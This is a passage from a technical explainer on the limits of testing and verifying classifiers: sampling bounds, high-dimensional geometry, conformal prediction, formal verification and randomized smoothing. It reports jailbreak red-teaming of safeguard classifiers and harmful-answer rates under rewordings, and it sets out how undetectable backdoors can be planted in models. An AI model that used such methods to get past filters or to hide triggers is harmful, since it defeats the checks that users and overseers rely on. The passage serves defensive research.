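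The testers made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without finding a strategy that got nearly fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the reward program then found universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The failed attempts were evidence of what those testers could do under those conditions, and others with better tools could do more.

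The $3/n$ rule for repeated runs also works for inputs. If $n$ inputs are drawn independently from a distribution and none is a failing input, the share of failing inputs under that distribution is at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the distribution the tester used, so a tester who writes messages in ordinary English learns nothing about coded ones. It also doesn't limit the worst-case error probability, because the remaining share could include an input that always fails. Such inputs can be very easy to miss when inputs have many dimensions.

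The $3/n$ rule also doesn't apply to the individual attempts in an adaptive search, because each depends on the ones before. One can instead treat the whole search as a single draw. If ten independent runs of the same search all find nothing, the chance that another run would succeed is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 unsuccessful runs, and the limit still applies only to that search method with that budget.

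A single search that finds nothing can be very weak evidence that no bad condition exists. In the task with 12,016 starting conditions, 89% of random searches found nothing above the threshold, although such conditions existed. One way to judge a search method is therefore to try it on conditions whose errors have already been measured, as Shi and colleagues did with a smaller set. With 32 tests per run, the search guided by a statistical model found one of the worst 2% of conditions in 87.5% of runs. If that search found nothing on a similar problem, this would be fairly good evidence that no comparably large group of bad conditions existed, but the search could easily miss a single bad condition.

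### Ways to report effort

The value of an unsuccessful search depends on the effort put into it, so testers need a way to describe that effort, but each of the common measures can be misleading.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 attempts | 0.0051 for the production version in Cunningham and colleagues | Many careless attempts make a system look safer |
| Time per failure | 26 minutes in Ziegler and colleagues | Depends on the testers' skill, tools and incentives |
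| Computation, as a share of the target's training | 14% in Wang and colleagues | Better search methods can make an old figure obsolete |
| Success rate of replayed attacks | 0.5% in *Constitutional Classifiers* | The attacks may have been designed for another system |
| Success rate at several budgets | The curves in Howe and colleagues | Needs a search that one can repeat many times |

The measures can also rank classifiers differently. The two-stage version in Cunningham and colleagues was as robust as the single classifier that reads prompts and answers together when measured by failures per 1,000 attempts, but less robust when measured by the average time needed to find a serious failure.

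Where an automated search is possible, success rates at several budgets are the most informative, because they show whether the search was still improving when it stopped. If the success rate was still rising, a larger budget would probably have found more failures. If it had leveled off, the search may have found every failure it could reach, or it may have got stuck, as the early Go opponents did. Restarting from a different point or with a different method helps to tell these cases apart.

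## Why passing tests cannot bound the worst case in high dimensions

An unsuccessful search can support a claim about the average error, or about what a similar search would find. To put a useful upper bound on the worst case, the tester must also know something about how the classifier behaves between the tested inputs. Modest knowledge of this kind is enough when inputs have few dimensions (the separate numbers that make up an input), but not when they have hundreds or thousands, as images and texts do.

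### Regions too small to hit

Suppose the failing inputs have total probability $\mu$ under the distribution from which a tester draws. The chance that $n$ independent tests all miss them is

$$(1-\mu)^n \approx e^{-n\mu}.$$

If a random test fails with probability $\mu = 10^{-9}$, the chance that a million tests all pass is 99.9%. By the $3/n$ rule, the tester would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

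Such small regions arise easily in many dimensions. Suppose a classifier reads $d$ independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, and fails only when all of them are below 0.1. The failing region is a tenth as wide as the domain in every direction, but its probability is $10^{-d}$. With nine numbers, that is the $10^{-9}$ above. With 20 numbers, a tester who ran a million random tests per second would need about 9.5 million years to have a 95% chance of finding a failing input, although anyone who knew the rule could write one down immediately.

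A very low average error doesn't help much either. Markov's inequality limits the share of inputs with a high error probability:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[p(x) \geq t] \leq \frac{\text{average error}}{t}.$$

If the average error is $10^{-6}$, at most two inputs in a million have an error probability of 0.5 or more, but the maximum could still be 1.

If every input occurs with at least a known probability $m$, Markov's inequality bounds the error probability $p(x)$ on each input $x$ by the average error divided by $m$. With 30 equally likely yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible inputs, so showing that none has an error probability above 0.01 requires an average error below about $10^{-11}$. With 300 features, the average error must be below about $5 \times 10^{-93}$, which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm.

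### How far smoothness helps

These calculations allow $p(x)$ to jump from 0 to 1 between neighboring inputs. If $p(x)$ changes gradually, each test also gives information about nearby inputs.

Let the inputs be points in $[0,1]^d$, and let the distance between two points be the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose $p(x)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If a tester measures $p$ exactly at one point, then $p$ is within $\eta$ of that value throughout a cube with sides of length $2\eta/L$ centered there. Filling the domain takes $(L/2\eta)^d$ such cubes. After measuring $p$ at the center of each, the tester knows that the supremum of $p$ lies between the highest measured value and that value plus $\eta$.

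For $L = 10$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the cubes have sides of 0.01, so the grid needs $100^d$ tests:

| Dimensions | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ |
| 784 (a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels) | $10^{1568}$ |

Even for a cruder answer, with $\eta = 0.5$, the grid needs $10^d$ tests. This number grows with $d$ unless $p$ is extremely smooth. If $L$ were 1, a single test at the center of the domain would determine $p$ everywhere to within 0.5, in any number of dimensions, but narrowing that to 0.05 would again take $10^d$ tests.

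No cleverer choice of test points can beat the grid. Suppose a tester has made fewer than $100^d$ tests and found $p = 0$ every time. Each test rules out values above 0.05 only within its own small cube, whose volume is $0.01^d$. Together the cubes have a volume below 1, so they leave some point $c$ uncovered, more than 0.005 from every test. Choose a radius $r$ slightly above 0.005, but small enough that no test lies within $r$ of $c$. Now consider a classifier whose error probability is a bump around $c$:

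$$p(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; L\,(r - \|x - c\|)\bigr).$$

This $p$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. It is 0 at every tested point and exceeds 0.05 at $c$. This classifier therefore has the same test results as one that never fails, and a tester who uses those results to report an upper bound of 0.05 is wrong about this classifier.

Using earlier results to choose the next test doesn't help, because the results are all 0 in both cases and so lead to the same choices. Choosing tests at random helps very little. In ten dimensions, if the bump is in a randomly chosen one of the $10^{20}$ cubes, the chance that any of a billion tests hits it is at most 1 in $10^{11}$.

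The argument applies to testers who see only the classifier's answers. A tester who can examine its weights may be able to do better, although the computation is very hard in general.

Whether real classifiers are smooth is a separate question. A deterministic classifier that makes any mistakes is usually not smooth at all, and even in a language model that samples its answers, $p(x)$ can change abruptly. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the target, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

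| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |

For both Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, the worst rewording asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". The exact ratios are doubtful, because importance sampling often underestimates very small probabilities and the highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high. But the researchers also checked with plain sampling, drawing 100 answers to each version of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

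The distance between two sentences has no natural scale. If we set the distance between the two wordings given to Llama-3.1-8B at 0.01, $L$ would have to be at least 28, and the grid would need at least $280^d$ tests.

### Failing inputs close to ordinary ones

An operator might limit the domain to ordinary inputs and small changes to them. For some distributions, this excludes very little, because in many dimensions most points lie close to any set that isn't too small. This property is called *concentration of measure*.

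Suppose each of the $d$ coordinates of an input is an independent standard Gaussian variable, and the failing set has probability 0.01. Among sets with this probability, a half-space stays farthest from the other points. One such half-space contains all points whose first coordinate is above 2.33. Half of all points have a positive first coordinate, so they lie within a distance of 2.33 of this half-space. Any other set with probability 0.01 therefore also lies within 2.33 of at least half of all points.

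The distance of 2.33 doesn't depend on $d$, but a typical point is about $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, which is 28 for 784 dimensions. Changing a typical point by 8% of its length is therefore enough to make it fail. For a failing set with probability $10^{-9}$, the distance is 6.0, or about a fifth of the typical length. A million random tests would almost certainly miss this set, even though half of all inputs are within that distance of it.

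The change must also go in the right direction, and random noise hardly moves a point that way, as in Robey and colleagues' two-class model. A random step would typically need a length of about 65 to move a point 2.33 towards a given half-space.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained a network to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they were on, in 500 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million random points, the network made no errors on 20 million new random points, but a gradient-guided search restricted to the spheres still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

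A simpler network in the same study shows how this can happen. It computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and answers "outer sphere" if the sum is above 1. It is right everywhere only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between about 0.59 and 1. A random point on the inner sphere has roughly 1/500 of its squared length in each direction, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, and individual mistakes cancel out. A point that lies entirely along one direction depends on a single coefficient. After training on a million examples, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the correct range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at $10^{-20}$ in one place and $10^{-11}$ in another, either of which is far too small to measure by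 sampling.

They also started this network with every coefficient correct and trained it from there. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps their search could find errors again.

For any classifier of these spheres, the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is provably at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{d}$. Here $\mu$ is the error rate on the inner sphere, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the average distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling that limit requires reducing the error rate to about one in 600,000.

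Errors were not inevitable even in this setting. With 50 million training examples, the simpler network learned every coefficient correctly and had no errors. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors in the first network, though it might have missed some.

Researchers disagree about how far any of this applies to real data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result for points on a sphere if a class takes up enough of the space. Photographs may not meet such a condition, because they make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays. For example, if 1% of inputs formed a cluster far from the rest, a classifier could fail on the whole cluster without failing anywhere near the other 99%.

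Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, therefore developed a way to estimate concentration from a dataset and applied it to standard image collections. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the best robustly trained image networks are much less robust than concentration allows, so concentration can't be the only reason they fail. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data lie on small subsets of the input space, and that a stronger version of this condition guarantees one exists. It also constructs a provably robust classifier for data near flat, low-dimensional subspaces, though real datasets might not have this structure.

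### Guarantees without assumptions about the data

A system that gives a set of labels instead of a single one can make the set larger when it is unsure. *Conformal prediction* does this with a guarantee that holds for any distribution, as long as the examples are independent draws from it. A common version works as follows:

1. Train any model on part of the data, and choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly.
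2. Compute the score of the true label for each of 999 examples that the model hasn't seen.
3. Take the 950th smallest of these scores as a threshold.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the set leaves out the true label at most 5% of the time.

That 5% is an average over inputs. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a predictor that is wrong 10% of the time for men and never for women. A worst-case guarantee would require the prediction set to have a 95% chance of including the true label at every input $x$, with the probability taken over the training data and the true label.

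Vovk proves that no useful predictor can guarantee this for every distribution. His result is a version of a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. If the guarantee holds, then at almost every input that has zero probability on its own, each possible label must appear in the predicted set with probability at least 95%. With ten labels, the set must contain at least 9.5 of them on average. A predictor that ignores the input and outputs all ten labels 95% of the time and none otherwise meets the guarantee with the same average of 9.5 labels.

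The proof resembles the hidden-bump argument. For an input $x$ and any label $y$, we can alter the distribution so that $y$ is always the true label in a tiny region around $x$. If the region is small enough, the training data almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the predictor behaves almost identically under both distributions. It must include $y$ at least 95% of the time under the altered distribution, and therefore under the original one. The same holds for every other label.

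Inputs with positive probability are an exception, because a predictor can use earlier examples of exactly the same input. On a computer, every possible message could have positive probability, but this doesn't help with a message that nobody has sent before.

One way to guarantee 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population is to guarantee 99.5% coverage overall. If the error is at most 0.5% overall, it can't exceed 5% in any such group, even if all the errors fall there. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) shows that for numerical predictions no method can do essentially better, so the prediction intervals have to be about as wide as those for 99.5% coverage.

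Useful guarantees become possible if the groups come from a simple enough collection, such as a short list of age bands. With more flexible collections, the problem returns in high dimensions. Suppose the groups are all the balls in the input space, each containing the inputs within some distance of a center. If the inputs have 784 dimensions and there are 391 or fewer examples, Barber and colleagues' theorem implies that no method beats the trivial one. The theorem assumes a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, which standard conformal methods satisfy.

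Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, set goals between average coverage and the impossible guarantee at every input, using the $L^q$ norms with $k$ in place of $q$. Average coverage is the case $k = 1$, and even $k = 2$ is difficult when the data contain only one label for each input. They therefore first average the error rate over a neighborhood of each input, and then bound the $L^k$ norm of these local averages by $\alpha$. Apart from a small adjustment for estimating the averaging weights, this gives

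$$\Pr[\text{local error rate} \geq \varepsilon] \leq (\alpha/\varepsilon)^k.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, at most a quarter of neighborhoods have an error rate of 20% or more. For $k = 3$, at most an eighth do. But with $k = 2$, up to 1% of neighborhoods could still have an error rate of 100%. A neighborhood with a low error rate can also contain individual inputs with a high one.

*Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) notes that coverage at each input is possible in a strong sense as the data grows without limit. For a finite dataset, *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other weaker goals, such as separate coverage for each true label.

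### Failures that someone has hidden

Whoever trains a classifier can also hide failures that no feasible search will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key alter an application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

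Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The company adds a check that treats part of each application, such as the last digits of some numbers, as a signature of the rest. The check overrides the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid.

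Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Assuming they do, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. If a random string has a $2^{-128}$ chance of being a valid signature, a tester who had tried a billion strings per second since the beginning of the universe would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one. If the original classifier never made mistakes, the altered one would pass every feasible test, but its worst-case error probability would be 1.

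Someone who reads this classifier's code might notice the signature check but couldn't trigger it. A second construction hides the tampering even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. The company replaces those weights with numbers that look Gaussian but contain a secret direction. Adding the secret vector to an input reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the answer. Telling these numbers from genuine Gaussian draws would require an efficient solution to lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the secret vector and use it on other inputs.

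These results limit what a certificate of robustness can achieve. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and a backdoored version of it produced classifiers that no efficient test could distinguish from them. An efficient inspector would have to either approve backdoored classifiers, in which every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong, or reject nearly all the robust ones. This doesn't rule out certificates for other kinds of classifier, or certificates that depend on how the training was done. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company had used them correctly.

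Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the lattice-based construction hides the tampering, but that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs even stronger than the backdoored ones. A tester might therefore fail to detect the backdoor and still discover that the classifier is unreliable.

Their own construction closes this gap for a different kind of failure, in which a network gives almost the same output for two very different inputs. It covers deep networks whose inputs are bounded whole numbers and whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer can produce such a pair from any input, while nobody else can efficiently produce any pair that comes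 close. The result also implies that honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs, which no efficient test can find.

An attacker who can only influence the labels of some training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that if a network can learn a secret trigger from labeled examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it the same way. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. But the defender still needs examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't provide.

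A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results. Even if the program gets $x + y$ itself wrong, this procedure fails at most about 39% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices of $u$ is almost certain to be right. The paper extends the method to classifiers and numerical predictors, but only where the correct answers are close to certain mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a polynomial. There is no obvious reason to expect the correct answers under a written policy about messages to be close to such a form.

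## Proving an upper bound over all inputs

If the input domain is small enough, a tester can put an upper bound on the worst-case error probability by testing every input. Otherwise, the bound has to come from a proof about the network's weights or from adding random noise to the input.

### Testing every input

Suppose a classifier reads a form with four questions and ten possible answers to each, so that there are 10,000 possible inputs. If the classifier is deterministic, one run on each input settles the worst case. If it samples its answers, the tester can run it $n$ times on each input. An input with $p(x) > \varepsilon$ gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. With $N$ inputs, the chance that any such input gets through is at most $N$ times as large. It is therefore at most $\delta$ if

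$$n \geq \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $N = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1,221 runs per input, or 12 million in all. If the tester sees no failures, every $p(x)$ is at most 0.01, with 95% confidence.

A tester who will make a claim only if every input passes needs fewer runs. A false claim then requires one particular bad input to pass, so the factor $N$ drops out and 300 runs per input are enough. But the longer test still supports a claim when some inputs fail. If 12 fail, the operator can remove them from the domain and keep the bound for the other 9,988.

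As with tests of a single input, the classifier has to be much better than the bound to pass. To have an even chance of making no errors in 12 million runs, it needs an error probability of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, averaged over the 10,000 inputs. A longer test can establish the same bound while allowing some errors. With 5,000 runs per input, it can allow up to 20 errors on each input, and a classifier with $p(x) = 0.001$ for every input is almost certain to pass.

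The total number of runs grows slightly faster than the number of inputs, which rules this method out for most classifiers. There are $2^{784}$ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about $10^{236}$, so nobody could run even a deterministic classifier once on each. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) notes that listing every possible output is intractable even for tiny changes to a single image.

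### Interval bounds and case splitting

Because a trained network is a fixed mathematical formula, *formal verification* can analyze a whole set of inputs at once. Many networks are built from neurons that compute a weighted sum $z$ of earlier values and output $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and two neurons, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The score for the wrong label is $a + b$, the score for the right label is always 1.5, and the network picks the label with the higher score. The simplest way to bound the wrong label's score is *interval bound propagation*, which works out a range for each value in turn:

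1. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU replaces negative values by 0, so $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1.
3. The sum $a + b$ therefore lies between 0 and 2.

Since 2 is more than 1.5, this calculation doesn't rule out a mistake. But $a + b$ is the absolute value of $x$, which never exceeds 1. The interval is loose because the third step allows $a$ and $b$ to both equal 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

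Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack in the bound. If $x \geq 0$, then $b = 0$ and $a$ is at most 1. If $x \leq 0$, then $a = 0$ and $b$ is at most 1. The wrong label's score is at most 1 in both cases, so the network never makes a mistake and its worst-case error probability is 0.

The same bounds also limit the error probability when the network samples its label. With two labels and the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, the probability of the wrong label is $1/(1+e^g)$, where $g$ is the right label's score minus the wrong label's. The intervals prove only that $g \geq -0.5$, which gives an upper bound of 0.62 on the worst-case error probability. The case split proves that $g \geq 0.5$, which lowers the bound to 0.38. Lowering it to 0.01 would require proving that $g \geq 4.6$ on every input.

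Kohli and colleagues call methods of this kind "sound but incomplete" when they don't split into enough cases. Any property they prove is true, but they may fail to prove a true property. Splitting on every neuron makes the method complete, because in each case we know which neurons output 0, and the network is then a linear function whose maximum is easy to find. But $n$ neurons can give up to $2^n$ cases.

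The best current tools reduce the need for splitting by bounding each neuron with straight lines. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the line $(x+1)/2$ never falls below $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and $(1-x)/2$ never falls below $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The two lines add up to 1 for every $x$, which proves the bound without splitting. In larger networks the lines are usually too loose to prove the bound, so the tool then splits some neurons.

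### What verifiers can handle

The best-known success is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studied 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs advice on whether to turn. It has 300 ReLU neurons, so splitting on all of them could produce $2^{300}$ cases. The method splits on a neuron only when it has to, and it could ignore many neurons altogether. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

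Testing every combination of 100 values for each of the five numbers would take ten billion tests and still miss the inputs between those values. The proofs cover those inputs too, without assuming that the network is smooth. But they cover only the stated properties, which don't specify the best advice in every situation.

These networks are now routine test cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The original runs had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found an input that violated it in the other 47.

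The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the competition's other problems.

| Networks | Input dimensions | Parameters | Inputs covered by each question | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | A stated range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety checks for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | Every state of the system | 6 | 6 | 0 |
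| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | A box around rewordings of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels of one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

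Only the control systems have proofs that cover the entire domain, and their inputs have at most six dimensions. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but each proof for it concerns a single photograph, so a bound for another photograph requires running the tool again.

The sentence classifiers are the closest to the message filter. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers who designed the problem reworded a sentence in several ways, some with typing errors and some written by a language model, and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The tool then checked whether the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box, and in 61% of cases it didn't. However, the point where it fails may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording nobody thought of may lie outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the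 language model that produces the numbers, which is much larger than the classifier.

Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. In the main part of the competition, the organizers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the fourth-place tool and one for the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although two researchers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input in question, but a claim that no violation exists is harder to check. The organizers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

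Another problem is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds at every step. The rounding can depend on the hardware or the batch size. A proof that the correct label scores highest by a tiny margin may therefore not hold when the network runs. It is safer to prove a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

### Why verification is hard in general

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An input that violates a property is easy to check once found. But a method that could quickly decide, for any network, whether such an input exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one.

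*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from by turning a logic puzzle into a small network. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of $m$ conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a standard NP-complete problem. The network has one input per variable. Two ReLU neurons per statement compute how true it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and two more per condition add up the values of its three statements and cap the total at 1. The output is the sum of these totals over all conditions.

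If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of conditions that hold. Allowing values in between doesn't raise the maximum output, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The maximum is therefore $m$ if the puzzle has a solution and at most $m - 1$ if it doesn't. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below $m$ would solve every such puzzle quickly.

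Wurm also classifies other questions about ReLU networks, combining earlier results with new ones:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does some allowed input give a forbidden output? | NP-complete |
| Does every allowed input give an output in the required range? | co-NP-complete |
| Does raising one input never lower the output? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a trigger, made from a finite set of values, that forces one label whatever the rest of the input is? | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
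| Could small errors in the stored weights lead to a forbidden output? | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |

The first two rows correspond to lower and upper bounds on the worst case. A single input on which a network fails is a short proof that it can fail. But for a co-NP-complete question, most computer scientists believe that some true claims that a network never fails have no short proof.

Looking for a backdoor trigger is harder still, because a trigger must work on *every* input, and each candidate needs its own verification. Wurm shows that no method can always determine whether such a trigger exists with a reasonable number of calls to an ordinary verifier, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

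Errors in the weights matter for chips that store numbers imprecisely or that radiation can disturb. With these errors, the equations are no longer linear, because an uncertain weight multiplies an uncertain value from an earlier neuron. This makes verification $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. Verification is this hard even for networks without ReLUs, which are otherwise easy to verify, and even if the errors are very small.

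All these results concern the hardest networks of each kind, so they don't imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify. For example, the winning tool answered many of the collision-avoidance questions in about two seconds each.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee for networks that are too large to verify, because it treats the network as a black box. Let $f$ be any deterministic classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to the input and returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

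$$g(x) = \text{the label } c \text{ that maximizes } \Pr[f(x + \sigma u) = c].$$

Here $u$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian variables, one for each dimension, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose the most likely label at $x$ has probability $p_A > 1/2$. Then $g$ gives the same label at every input whose straight-line distance from $x$ is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

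where $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability $p_A$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

The proof uses half-spaces again. When the input moves by a distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some of the copies may leave the region where $f$ gives label A. Among all regions that contain a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the one that loses the most is a half-space that the cloud moves directly away from. Its share falls from $p_A$ to

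$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. This is still above 1/2 as long as $r < R$.

The same expression bounds the error probability of a system that adds noise to the input once and returns $f$'s output for that single noisy copy. If $p_A = 0.99$ at one input and A is the correct label for every input within a distance of 0.5, the error probability is at most 9.2% at all of those inputs, and no measurements are needed at the others.

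The tester doesn't know $p_A$ and has to estimate it by sampling. If $f$ gives the same label to all of 1,000 noisy copies, then $p_A$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is 1.23 for $\sigma = 0.5$. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, $R$ rises only to 1.91. More noise also increases $R$, but $f$ can't recognize a photograph with too much noise.

The guarantee is local, so each new input needs its own set of noisy copies. Covering a whole domain this way is no more feasible than covering it with a grid. If each of 784 pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, covering all the images would take more than $10^{600}$ balls of radius 1.16.

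The method also guarantees only that the prediction is stable near $x$, not that it is correct. If $f$ mistakes a cat for a dog in 99% of noisy copies, the method certifies "dog" throughout the neighborhood. The result bounds the error probability only if we know the correct label at $x$ and know that it stays the same nearby.

The value of the guarantee also depends on how one measures distance. An attacker who can change each of $d$ pixel values by up to $r$ can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to $r\sqrt{d}$, so a radius of $R$ protects against changes of at most $R/\sqrt{d}$ per value. With $R = 1.16$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.021 (about five of the 255 brightness steps) for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and 0.003 (less than one step) for the 150,528 values that VGG-16 takes as input. Larger images can often tolerate more noise, which partly offsets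 this.

### Search and proof as dual problems

Christiano suggested treating the search for failures and the task of proving there are none as *dual* problems. In optimization, this term describes a pair of problems in which any solution to one limits what the other can achieve. An adversary searches for an input on which the system behaves badly. The dual problem is to list every input and show that the system handles each one well. Testing every input produces such a list, but its length grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

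Verification can avoid checking every input individually by bounding the score over a larger set that is easier to analyze. In the two-neuron example, $a$ and $b$ both depend on $x$, and no input raises the wrong label's score above 1. The interval calculation lets $a$ and $b$ vary separately between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2. If this bound had been below 1.5, three lines of arithmetic would have proved that no input could reach 1.5. Splitting the calculation into cases rules out some combinations of $a$ and $b$ that no input can produce, which makes the bound tighter but the proof longer.

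This view also suggests training the network so that even a cheating adversary fails. Christiano thought verification might be feasible if developers trained a model to be easy to verify and tried to prove only an easy property that it satisfied by a wide margin. Kohli and colleagues did something similar for images using interval bounds, which are quick to compute. Training can adjust the network's weights to tighten these bounds.

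Ladner and colleagues report recent results for networks trained with such bounds. One network labeled 83.54% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.04% kept the correct label when every pixel could change by up to 2/255, a barely visible amount. The tool could not settle another 6.58% within 1,000 seconds per image.

### What to verify against

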